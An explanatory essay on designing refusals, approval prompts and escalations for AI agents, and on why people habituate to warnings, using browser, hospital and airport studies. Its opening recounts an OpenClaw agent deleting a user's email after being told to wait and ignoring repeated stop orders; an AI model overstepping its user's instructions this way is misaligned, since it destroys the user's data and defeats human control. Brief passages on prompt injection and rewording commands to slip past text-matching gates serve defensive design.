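# Calibrating friction in AI safeguards: refusals, confirmations and escalations that people do not learn to click through

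## What is friction in an AI product, and what is it for?

Friction is any deliberate obstacle between a person, or an AI agent, and an action. In AI products it can be a refusal, a request for approval, a delay, an identity check or a referral to someone else. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses a series of steps toward a goal and carries them out through other software, for instance by reading mail, editing files or placing orders. Software designers mostly try to remove obstacles, but they add friction because some actions are far harder to undo than to delay.

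A user can easily believe that an obstacle exists when it does not, as an incident from February 2026 shows. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw to archive old email. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she asked what it would archive or delete in another inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to." It started deleting anyway. Her screenshots, quoted in Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, show that the agent proposed to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a keep list, then carried on after Yue repeatedly ordered it to stop. She ran to the computer and killed the processes by hand.

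Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* relays Yue's explanation, "compaction." A language model works from a context window, a session memory of limited size that holds the conversation and everything the agent has read. When the window fills up, the software compresses the older contents and loses detail. A big inbox fills the window quickly, and the order to wait could have been lost in the compression. This is plausible, but it is her inference. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. That doesn't fit well with forgetting, though a model's account of its own past behavior is poor evidence either way.

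### Instructions and gates

Whatever the cause, Yue's condition was a sentence in a chat. It could influence the model, but nothing else restricted what the model could do with her mail.

In the inbox incident, a check outside the model could have replaced the instruction. To delete an email, a model writes a tool call, which names an operation and its details (delete this message, transfer this sum), and an ordinary program reads the call and carries it out. A programmer can add a gate at that point, which is a check that makes the program hold certain calls until a person answers. The gate works even if the model has forgotten or misread the rule. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, draws the same lesson from the incident, that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

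Developers of agents make this distinction themselves. Anthropic explains in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the surrounding program controls what may run. That program checks the user's "deny" rules, then the "ask" rules, then the "allow" rules, and applies the first match. OpenClaw's developers describe written guardrails as "soft guidance only" and say that hard enforcement comes from approvals, tool policy and sandboxing. As of May 2026, though, their default for a trusted single user let the agent run commands on the host computer without asking, which they call intentional.

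Approvals, when a user turns them on, are a much stronger safeguard than a written instruction to the agent. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, as they stood in July 2026, a command that needs approval waits for it. If no approval screen is reachable, OpenClaw denies the command by default. If someone alters the command after the request has gone out, the software refuses to run it. These approvals cover only commands on the host computer, so whether they would have saved Yue's email depends on how her agent reached the mailbox. She may still have had another way to stop it. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told her OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop," but the orders that Landymore quotes all contained other words.

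*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. It calls plain-language rules that the model itself has to apply "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave." Part of the concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

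But some promises hold up well. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) gave an OpenClaw assistant a few written rules against leaking a file of secrets and invited the public to email it. The assistant received more than 6,000 messages, some from people posing as system administrators or incident responders, and never leaked the secrets. Anthropic had trained the model to resist prompt injection, and the model identified the situation fairly early as some kind of security exercise. Irarrázaval also changed the setup partway so that the assistant handled each email in a fresh context, whereas Yue's instruction had to last through a long session full of other text. A written rule can be reliable under some conditions and be lost under others, and the user usually can't see which conditions apply.

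Gates can also miss actions they are meant to block. A Claude Code rule that blocks the command "git push" (which uploads code) works by matching text, so it does not catch the same upload written slightly differently. For limits that do not depend on wording, Anthropic points users to a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the operating system restricts which files and network addresses the agent can reach. UT Austin course slides on agent permissions describe the two settings as "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" A sandbox limits what the agent can touch without taking up anyone's time, and people encounter friction when the agent must ask.

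### Refusal, confirmation and escalation

In a refusal, the product declines all or part of a user's request. Cybersecurity is the clearest current case. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold, meaning that, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards for release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists "blocking safeguards" among its protections. When one of these blocks a request, the user gets a refusal with no button to override it.

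Confirmation leaves the decision with the user. The product sends an approval request, which asks someone to allow or deny an action before it runs. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026, works this way. It lets OpenAI's always-on personal agents, called dots, shop for Pro subscribers in the United States. According to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), the user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint.

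Escalation passes a decision to someone or something else, such as a human reviewer, a crisis line, a parent or a stronger check. OpenClaw's "auto" setting can escalate a command twice. Commands on the user's approved list run at once. Any other command goes first to an automated reviewer, a model that decides in the user's place whether the command may run, and can then go to a person.

These forms combine. An escalation may end in an approval request, and a denied approval request has the same effect on an agent as a refusal.

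### Four jobs

The Wallet screen can do four jobs in what looks like a single step, and the person holding the phone has to do something very different for each.

It can inform a decision by showing the buyer the items and the total, which the buyer may not have known because the agent did the shopping. This works only if the buyer reads them, understands them and knows enough to spot a mistake. Informing a decision is the most demanding of the four jobs, and probably what most people mean when they say that a human approves what the agent does.

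It can also give the buyer time to reconsider. Even someone who learns nothing new from the screen may benefit from a pause, because the impulse passes or they begin to have doubts. The value of the pause depends on what follows it. A delay is worth little before a purchase that the shop will refund, but Yue had asked for one between being told what would be deleted and the deletion itself.

The face scan has a third purpose, which is to deter misuse. A thief or child with an unlocked phone cannot complete the purchase. Refusals of dangerous requests serve the same purpose by making harm more difficult to do. This kind of friction needs almost no attention from honest users, who can pass the scan while thinking about something else.

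The approval leaves a record, which can help the buyer show what they did and did not agree to. It can equally help the company by shifting responsibility to whoever pressed the button. Ahmed reports the researcher Kate Crawford's complaint about "accountability laundering," in which firms blame the algorithm when something goes wrong. An approval request lets a firm blame the user too. A record also offers only limited protection. Luitel (2026) argues in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that precise tracking of an agent's spending doesn't help when the agent buys something its owner did not approve.

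A confirmation message can record a user's approval without informing the user. Suppose an agent orders the right printer cartridge, but in a box of ten. The screen shows the quantity and the price. The owner, who has approved forty sensible purchases this month, lifts the phone for the scan that approves the order and puts it away. The log now holds a valid approval, but the owner never decided to buy ten cartridges. The owner clicked through, which means approving or dismissing a message without examining its content. Something similar happened in Yan's experiment, where people supervised a simulated agent that sometimes overreached, meaning it went beyond what its user had asked for. Participants who had set rules in advance had themselves approved most of the overreach that got through, and in a product each of those approvals would have looked like consent.

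So whether an approval request works depends on what it is for. A company's lawyers and its safety team could look at the same screen and correctly reach opposite verdicts.

### Counting the errors

To judge how well friction informs, one has to count two kinds of mistakes. For example, instead of asking the user, Claude Code's auto mode reviews the agent's actions with a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories, here "harmful" and "harmless." Yan points out about a similar component that the two errors have different consequences. A harmful action labeled harmless may get past the rules, while a harmless action labeled harmful usually causes an unnecessary request or block.

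The base rate is the share of all actions considered that are harmful. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer, human or machine, stops, and the miss rate is the share it lets through, so the two add up to 100 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer flags or blocks.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 actions, a base rate of 1 percent, a catch rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent.

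| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 (caught) | 1 (missed) | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 (false alarms) | 891 (correctly left alone) | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The check is right about nine in ten harmful actions and nine in ten harmless ones, but only 9 of the 108 actions it flags are harmful, or one in twelve. Someone asked to approve each flagged action will waste their time on eleven of every twelve requests. The cause is the low base rate of harmful actions. Harmless actions are so common that even the small share flagged by mistake far outnumbers the harmful actions caught. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, the same check would raise about 111 false alarms for each harmful action it caught, with no change in accuracy.

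The table also shows why the approval rate, the share of all requests that people approve, is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch harmful actions. If all 1,000 actions went to a human reviewer with no classifier in between, a perfect reviewer would stop the ten harmful ones and approve 99 percent. Someone who clicked through everything would stop none of them, yet their approval rate would be only one percentage point higher.

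### Why good requests add up to bad protection

Wang and colleagues found approval requests in 15 of the 21 agent products they surveyed. They note that one coding task, such as reorganizing a login system, can set off dozens of requests, one for each file change or command, and they describe the users as "OK-button machines." What they fear is called habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. Something similar happened to Yue, who told her critics that she had become overconfident because the workflow had gone well on a small test inbox for weeks.

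Designers know that people tire of being asked for approval. The standard approval request in Claude Code offers four answers, two of which reduce future requests. One stops the questions about that kind of command, and the other hands review to the classifier.

Each request may be defensible on its own, but they all draw on the same person's attention, and whoever adds one does not bear the loss when it takes attention from the others. Suppose an agent sends its user 100 approval requests a week, 10 of them for harmful actions, and the user stops 9. The product team then adds requests for a type of action that nobody had been reviewing, which means 200 more requests a week, about 1 of them for a harmful action. If the user stays as careful as before, the expected number of harms stopped rises from 9 to 9.9. But if the extra requests lower the catch rate from 90 percent to 80, the user stops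 only 8.8 of the 11, and the product is slightly more dangerous despite sending three times as many requests. The break-even catch rate is about 82 percent, so a drop of about eight points cancels the benefit of the new requests.

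## Why do people stop reading warnings, and which do they still heed?

The harm in that last example came from an assumed fall in the user's catch rate. Security researchers have measured such falls, mostly with browser warnings and app permissions, but their results seem to conflict. In the laboratory, people start paying less attention to a warning the second time they see it. But in a 2013 study of 25 million real browser warnings, most users heeded five of the six types.

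### How habituation works

Biologists have found habituation in every organism they have studied, from single-celled protozoa to people. It saves energy for real danger by reducing reactions to harmless things. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, explain the process with a theory from neurobiology. When a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it. The next time, the brain automatically compares what the person sees with that model, before any conscious decision. If the two match, the response weakens, and each further match makes the model more stable. If they differ, attention returns, which researchers call sensitization. The model also fades when the person hasn't seen the warning for a while, so the same warning then looks partly new and some of the response recovers.

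When people stop reading a warning, Vance and colleagues see the root cause as "an obligatory neurobiological response" rather than carelessness. That is a bit strong, because people can also ignore a warning on purpose, and a brain scan that shows habituation doesn't rule that out.

Processes other than habituation can produce the same quick click. Tiredness weakens a person's response to everything, including new sights. A habit is a learned action, such as pressing the left-hand button whenever a box appears. Someone who has seen many false alarms may come to believe that the next one is false too, which is the "crying wolf" effect. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Changing how a warning looks should help against habituation, but it doesn't give people a reason to trust a warning that is usually wrong.

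### From the scanner to the phone

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, looked for habituation in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Activity in the visual processing centers dropped sharply after people saw a warning for the second time and kept falling as they saw it again. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) gives a fuller account, covering 25 people in the scanner and another 80 at their own computers, where mouse movements served as a sign of attention.

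The group also designed a "polymorphic" warning, which keeps changing its appearance to resist habituation. They tried twelve variations and kept the four that held attention best: a symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom. People habituated less to this warning than to a conventional one, both in the scanner and at their desks.

People whose brains respond less strongly to a warning may still behave just as safely, because they may recognize it at a glance and make the right choice without studying it. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) therefore tested attention and behavior in separate experiments in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*.

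In the attention experiment, 15 people lay in a scanner for half an hour a day on five consecutive days and rated the severity of warnings while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They saw 20 fixed warnings four times a day and another 20 in four different versions, mixed in with pictures of ordinary software. The average number of fixations (points where the eye rests) fell by about a fifth, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, so participants were still looking at the warnings, though less than before. Overnight they recovered only about a third of a fixation, too little to offset the decline. In the brain scans, the overnight recovery was significant on days two to four but had disappeared by day five.

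For the behavior experiment, the researchers built an app store that 102 students used on their own phones over three working weeks. The students believed that the store belonged to someone else. Each weekday they downloaded and ranked three apps. A permission warning appeared before each download, and about a third of the warnings listed something alarming, such as deleting the user's photos or charging purchases to their credit card. The students had passed a quiz on the four forbidden permissions and been told to reject any app that requested one. They had also been told that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

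Everyone knew the right answer, so the share of risky apps that students rejected is a catch rate. It fell from 87 percent to 64 percent overall. It ended at 76 percent for students whose warning kept changing in appearance and at 55 percent for those who always saw the same design. With the fixed design, the miss rate more than tripled, from 13 percent to 45 percent, and the students saw fewer than five warnings a day.

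The odds of a correct rejection seemed to be about 2.2 times as high after a day or more without warnings, though this estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues reply that students who saw the changing design also suffered no harm, yet stayed far more careful. Because the researchers assigned students to the two groups at random, this is a good answer for the gap between them. It does not explain why the catch rate fell by 11 points even with the changing design. Learned distrust of the warnings could explain that drop as well as habituation could.

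The changing design slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In the researchers' statistical model, each fixed warning lowered the odds of a correct rejection by about 2.7 percent, and each changing one by about 1.2 percent. If those rates held, students with the changing design would also fall to 55 percent, after roughly seven weeks instead of three. The analysis also leaves out the apps with harmless permissions, so it gives the catch rate without the false-alarm rate. A design that made students suspicious of everything would have scored well too.

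### When ordinary messages wear out the rare warning

People can be habituated to a warning they have never seen, because a weakened response to one message can carry over to another that looks like it. Psychologists call this generalization.

In a field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell (2010, *Trained to accept?*) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog looked like a software license agreement, which installers require everyone to accept, the more blindly users accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made them less likely to consent. Users had apparently learned from years of compulsory agreements to accept dialogs that looked similar, and cookie banners have probably reinforced the habit since.

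*The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested generalization with 600 people recruited online. Participants sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons, believing that the pictures came from live websites outside the researchers' control. After each picture, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue." After either the first or the fifteenth picture, a fake security warning appeared instead of the notification.

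One of the warnings, a request for the user's location, looked much like the score notification. About a quarter of people accepted it when it came first, and nearly half did when it came after fourteen notifications. A request to install a browser extension looked a little less like the notification. Its acceptance rose from about a quarter to just under 40 percent, an increase that was barely significant on a one-sided test. Acceptance did not change significantly for two messages that looked different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet that contained macros.

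To check for tiredness, the researchers also showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. These participants reacted about as quickly after one picture as after fifteen, so they were not simply worn out. A weakness of the experiment is that the four warnings differed in content as well as appearance. An unexpected program download is alarming in itself, and only about 3 percent of people accepted it at either point.

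The most recent evidence is a December 2025 journal article that shares its main title with earlier work and adds two field experiments and an fMRI study. Habituation again carried over from notifications to security warnings, and *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) argues that this can happen even to people who can consciously tell the two apart. Giving warnings a different look reduced the problem, as did giving people a different way to respond to them. However, most of the brain-imaging work on warnings comes from one circle of researchers, many of them at Brigham Young University, and it would be more convincing if others had repeated it.

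Software companies value a consistent look, but it makes warnings easier to ignore. If an agent uses the same box for every approval request, from reading a file to deleting a database, its users get into the habit of approving harmless requests and carry that habit over to the dangerous ones.

People also miss warnings because they are busy. Sophos' *Why people ignore security alerts up to 87% of the time* (2016) helped spread a figure from Jenkins, Vance and colleagues, who studied warnings that interrupt another task. The 87 percent is the worst case. In slides titled *What Does the Brain Tell Us about Usable Security?*, Vance describes a version in which people memorized a seven-digit code, dealt with a security warning, and then had to pick out the code from four similar ones. While trying to remember the code, they disregarded 22.9 percent of the warnings.

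Better timing can help. According to Security Magazine, people were most attentive to security messages that appeared after a video, while they waited for a page to load, or after they had finished interacting with a website. A reminder to install an update can wait for such a moment, but a warning about the page someone is opening can't.

### What people did with 25 million warnings

Figures like 87 percent fit a common belief that nearly everyone ignores security warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) compared this belief with data from Firefox and Chrome users who shared usage statistics. The data covered 25.4 million warnings that users could override, mostly from May and June 2013. The table gives the bypass rate, which the paper calls the clickthrough rate: the share of warnings after which the user continued to the site. This share includes people who read the warning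 and decided it was wrong.

| Type of warning | Bypass rate in Firefox | Bypass rate in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site imitates another to steal passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser cannot confirm a private connection to the real site) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The common belief is therefore wrong for five of the six types. But it is truer than the table suggests, because Chrome's SSL warning, which most people overrode, made up two-thirds of all the warnings in the data. When each rate is weighted by how often the warning appeared, the overall bypass rate is a little over half.

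Earlier laboratory studies had found much higher override rates, up to 100 percent for one Internet Explorer warning. The difference is partly due to older warning designs and partly to the laboratory setting. In one study that Akhawe and Felt review, 53 percent of participants overrode an SSL warning on a bank's website, but only 36 percent did among those who logged in with their own passwords instead of playing a role. In another, more than 40 percent said the setting had influenced them because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

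In real use, people mostly heeded the warnings that were accurate. Nearly every malware and phishing warning was correct, whereas SSL warnings often came from a badly configured server rather than an attack. Chrome's malware warnings were an exception. Their bypass rate varied between 11 and 25 percent from week to week, while Firefox's stayed within a percentage point of its average. Akhawe and Felt think this happened because well-known sites accidentally loaded content, such as an advertisement, from a dangerous address. Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, which users may not have believed because they trusted the site. Firefox blocked the dangerous part without showing a warning.

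The same data contain signs of habituation. The most common SSL error made up 56 percent of Chrome's SSL warnings, and users overrode it 82 percent of the time. Expired certificates made up 18 percent, and users overrode those warnings 57 percent of the time. Users also overrode the most common error faster, about half of the time within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. But the most common error tends to appear on every visit to the same site, where it is usually harmless, while an expired certificate is a surprise on a site that used to work. Click speed alone therefore can't distinguish habituated users from those who have learned which error to ignore.

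Some of the 37-point gap in bypass rates between the two browsers' SSL warnings arose because Firefox could remember an exception, whereas Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose a user turns back from one faulty site and visits a second one nine times. In Firefox, the user sees two warnings and overrides one, a bypass rate of 50 percent. In Chrome, the user sees ten warnings and overrides nine, a rate of 90 percent, although the risk is identical. Comparing approval rates between two AI agents could be misleading in the same way if only one lets users set standing rules, which are advance instructions to allow, ask about or never permit a type of action.

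Chrome also refused to let users past SSL errors on some important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. These refusals made up a fifth of its SSL warnings, compared with 1 percent in Firefox, and the bypass rate excludes them. If users would have turned back at those sites anyway, this exclusion could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. A product that blocks the most serious cases may therefore have a higher bypass rate on the rest, while protecting people better.

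Extra steps and information did little. Firefox users had to click three times to get past an SSL warning, but about 85 percent of those who reached the last box confirmed it. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people decide once and then carry the decision through. Chrome users clicked the "Help me understand" button on 1.6 percent of SSL warnings. Some people did think about the choice, however. About a fifth of the time, Firefox users who opened the last box unticked the option to remember the exception, which suggests that they wanted to visit the site but did not quite trust it.

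Linux users overrode Firefox's phishing warnings 35 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for Windows users, although Linux does nothing to stop phishing. If Linux users are more skilled on average, as Akhawe and Felt assume, skill may make people more confident without making them safer. Companies that sell coding agents to programmers should therefore not rely on their users' expertise to protect them.

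### Obeying a warning without understanding it

Google's researchers then redesigned the SSL warning that most Chrome users overrode. They had already tested a copy of Firefox's warning in Chrome, which raised adherence, the share of warnings that people obey, to 44 percent. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) wanted people to understand the new version or, failing that, to stay safe anyway. They removed the technical terms, which lowered the text from an eleventh-grade reading level to between sixth and seventh grade. They also used what they call opinionated design, making the button back to safety bright blue and the link to the site plain text that appeared only after a click on "Advanced."

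A field experiment on Chrome's warnings tested the text and the design separately. Adherence was 30.9 percent with the old text and old design, 32.1 percent with new text in the old design, and 58.3 percent with new text in the new design. A version with a yellow background, which the researchers had expected to signal risk better, did slightly worse than the gray one. After Chrome adopted the gray version for everyone, adherence rose from 37 to 62 percent, and it was still 61 percent several months later. Novelty probably doesn't explain the gain, because most users saw at most one such warning a month and the effect did not fade.

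The new text hardly improved comprehension. In a survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49 percent correctly chose that a hacker might read the email, rather than that the computer might get malware. That was up from 38 percent with the old text, but no better than guessing between the two answers. Most people also overestimated the danger. When the warning concerned Bank of America's website, 65 percent thought a hacker could see everything on a list that included the documents on their own computer.

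So the new warning stops people but informs few of them. The 62 percent who heeded it include both people it saved from an eavesdropper and people who turned away from a harmless site. The researchers could not tell which warnings marked real attacks, so the figure doesn't show what share of attacks the warning prevented. Stopping both groups is worthwhile in a browser, since leaving a page is usually only a small inconvenience. It would be less worthwhile in an agent, because the user asked for the work. A big blue "deny" button might prevent some overreach, but it would also block much of what the user wanted.

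Another approach is to make people look at the words that matter. *Revisiting Pop-Up Fatigue and Approaches to Prevent It* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2013 experiment with "attractors", interface elements that draw or force the eye to a particular field in a dialog. Participants answered the same dialog repeatedly until the text in that field changed. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately, according to Vance and colleagues' review. Attractors that delayed people's responses made an informed decision two to three times as likely.

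That is a large effect, though in an artificial task where missing the text had no consequences. The 2013 experiment also showed everyone the dialog many times before changing it, so it could not measure how attention falls as exposure grows. The follow-up varied how often the dialog appeared, and people who saw it more frequently were about a third as likely to notice the change at once. Forcing people to read also takes time on every harmless message. A programmer who gets dozens of approval requests in an afternoon would soon look for the setting that turns them off.

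### Severity tiers in hospitals

If attention is scarce, a product could save its interruptions for the most serious cases. Hospitals have tried this with software that alerts prescribers to drug interactions. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two academic medical centers that used the same database of interactions. One center interrupted prescribers in the same way for every interaction. The other blocked the most dangerous combinations, interrupted for moderate ones but let prescribers override the alert, and showed the mildest only as information. Across 71,350 alerts, prescribers complied with 29 percent at the tiered center and 10 percent at the other.

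For the most severe alerts the gap was even wider, with compliance at 100 percent at the tiered center and 34 percent at the other. Prescribers at the tiered center could not override these alerts, so their compliance was forced. More worrying, prescribers without tiers overrode two-thirds of even the most dangerous warnings. The moderate alerts are a fairer test because people at both centers could override them, and compliance was 29 percent with tiers and 10 percent without. Two hospitals can differ in many ways besides their software, but a difference this large makes a decent case for tiers.

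Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied repetition more directly, in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*. They analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians, who got reminders about their patients' care. With each additional reminder in the same visit, clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept one. About a third of all reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient, and the likelihood of acceptance fell by another 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats.

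But newly introduced reminders kept their effect over time, whereas simple habituation would predict a decline. The amount of work clinicians had made no difference either. They seem to have responded to how informative an alert was. A second reminder about the same patient gives a doctor very little new information, especially if the doctor had a good reason to decline the first.

### Is it rational to ignore warnings?

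The security researcher Cormac Herley had made a similar argument about computer users in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He argued that most people who reject security advice are being sensible, rather than lazy or ignorant as security experts tend to assume, because following it would take more effort than avoiding the harm is worth. If users spent even a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses. He also wrote that effectively all certificate warnings, which include SSL warnings, appeared to be false alarms.

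The "externalities" of the title are costs that fall on someone other than the person who causes them. The writer of a warning spends nothing when millions of people stop to read it. If reading a warning properly takes ten seconds and the reader's time is worth $7.25 an hour, each reading costs about two cents. If ignoring a true warning would cost $100, reading warnings is worthwhile only when more than about one in 5,000 is true, even for a reader who never makes a mistake.

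Herley's averages hide a lot of variation, however. Felt and colleagues point out that people in Syria saw SSL warnings when the telecom ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users, and people in China saw them during attacks on Google and GitHub. For a dissident, one true warning could matter more than all the time they ever lose to false ones. And people who face such risks can't always tell which warning will be true.

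His argument explains several findings better than habituation does. It fits the browser users who heeded malware warnings but overrode SSL warnings, and the bank customers who grew more careful when they had to type their own passwords. It also fits the clinicians who kept accepting new reminders but became less likely to accept repeated ones. These people were responding to how likely a warning was to be useful, or to how much they stood to lose.

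The idea that people weigh costs and benefits explains the app store experiment less well. Both groups of students faced the same permissions and the same possible loss of course credit, so a change in the box's color should not have made them 21 points more careful. The Batman experiment is also hard to explain this way. Fourteen harmless score reports gave people no information about whether sharing their location was safe, yet the reports nearly doubled the share who agreed to do so.

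Both accounts can be true of the same person. Habituation saves people effort that would usually be wasted, and most of the time it leads to the choice that Herley would defend. The two accounts predict different behavior in the rare case that is dangerous but looks ordinary. Someone who was weighing each warning would slow down when the stakes rose, but a habituated person slows down only when the warning looks different. A new design can therefore make people look again, but if the warning is still wrong nearly every time, they will soon have a good reason to stop.

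## Are people reviewing AI agents' requests or clicking through them?

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its individual requests. Anthropic published the figure in August 2026, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and took it as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may well do so, but we can't tell from the approval rate alone, because even the perfect reviewer in the earlier example of 1,000 actions approved 99 percent.

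Inferring carelessness from a high approval rate is a base-rate fallacy, because it ignores how often requests are harmful. Suppose that 3 in every 100 requests are harmful. A user who rejects only those three has an approval rate of 97 percent. A user who rejects 3 requests in 100 at random has the same approval rate but lets nearly every harmful action through. When harm is common, the approval rate does limit the share of harmful requests that people could have caught. If 10 percent of requests were harmful, people who reject 3 percent could have stopped at most 30 percent of the harmful ones. But coding agents probably propose harmful actions far less often than that, in which case the approval rate sets no useful limit.

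Anthropic supports its interpretation by comparing commands with plans. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so people do push back within the same product. But someone who read both with equal care would still reject plans more often. A plan can be too ambitious or start from the wrong file, and rejecting it wastes little work because the agent hasn't begun. A single command is usually a routine step toward something the user already wants. Anthropic can't use the two rejection rates to compare attention without knowing what share of the plans and what share of the commands deserved rejection.

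### Measuring attention

A useful measure has to distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. The most direct is a planted test, in which the company slips in a request it knows to be harmful, makes sure that approving it does nothing, and records the reviewer's answer. The share of these requests that reviewers reject is the catch rate. If the company also records how many requests came before each test, it can see whether the catch rate falls as a session goes on.

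Ordinary logs provide weaker evidence. An answer that arrives faster than anyone could read the message shows that the user didn't read it, but a slow answer may only mean that the user was doing something else. Approval rates are more informative when a company splits them by risk. People who approve database deletions as often and as quickly as file listings are probably not telling them apart. Users who work around the requests by turning them off drop out of the approval rate, so it covers only the people who left them on.

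Airports have long used planted tests to check baggage screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's luggage. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. The software tracks each screener's catch rate, and at many airports, under European Union rules, a screener who falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass an exam before returning to the X-ray machine. *Aviation Security* (GAO, 2016), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a similar monthly threshold in the United States, but the government keeps the number secret. American testers also try to smuggle real objects through checkpoints, and an officer who misses one must leave that duty until retrained.

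Screeners at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied caught 88 percent of the fake threats, but some of the fakes were easy to recognize as fakes. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images, and by their ratings 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. These problems affected 65 percent of the images of loose items in trays, compared with 8 percent of the images of bags. A screener who learns to spot them will score well without getting better at finding weapons.

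A software company that plants tests will face the same difficulty. A planted command to erase the whole disk during a task about the color of a button is easier to notice than a real attack written to blend in.

### Missing what one seldom sees

Airports plant fake threats partly because real ones are so rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that rarity itself makes people miss things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) recounts that the miss rate in their simulated baggage search rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. This rare-target effect differs from habituation to a message because it appears even when every image is new. People who seldom find a target tend to stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting one. Some also get used to pressing the "nothing here" button and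 press it before they have finished looking.

The best test of the effect in real work comes from breast cancer screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They spread these mammograms over nine months, so cancers still made up only about 1 percent of what the radiologists read. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case, the system revealed that it was a test. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

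The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20 percent in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance. The rarity of cancer was not the only difference between the settings, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. But one would expect doctors to try harder in the clinic, where a real patient seemed to be at stake, and they missed more cancers there.

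Harmful requests from an agent are rare, and each kind is rarer still. A user might see one dangerous deletion in a year and never see an agent send a password to a stranger. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs) used data from millions of searches to study such rare targets and found that people are especially prone to miss them.

Many obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect fail. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to remove it. Making people wait before they could answer didn't work, and neither did filming them or showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. The result on waiting is directly relevant to friction in AI safeguards, because a countdown on the "approve" button is among the easiest obstacles to add.

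Planting extra targets for people to find worked better. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Students found more of the rare Ts when the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained one and pointed it out after each answer. In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and planting only Ts helped them find Ts but not Os. A company that tests its users only with planted file deletions should therefore not expect them to get better at spotting leaked passwords. A later experiment suggested that the extra trials help by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit.

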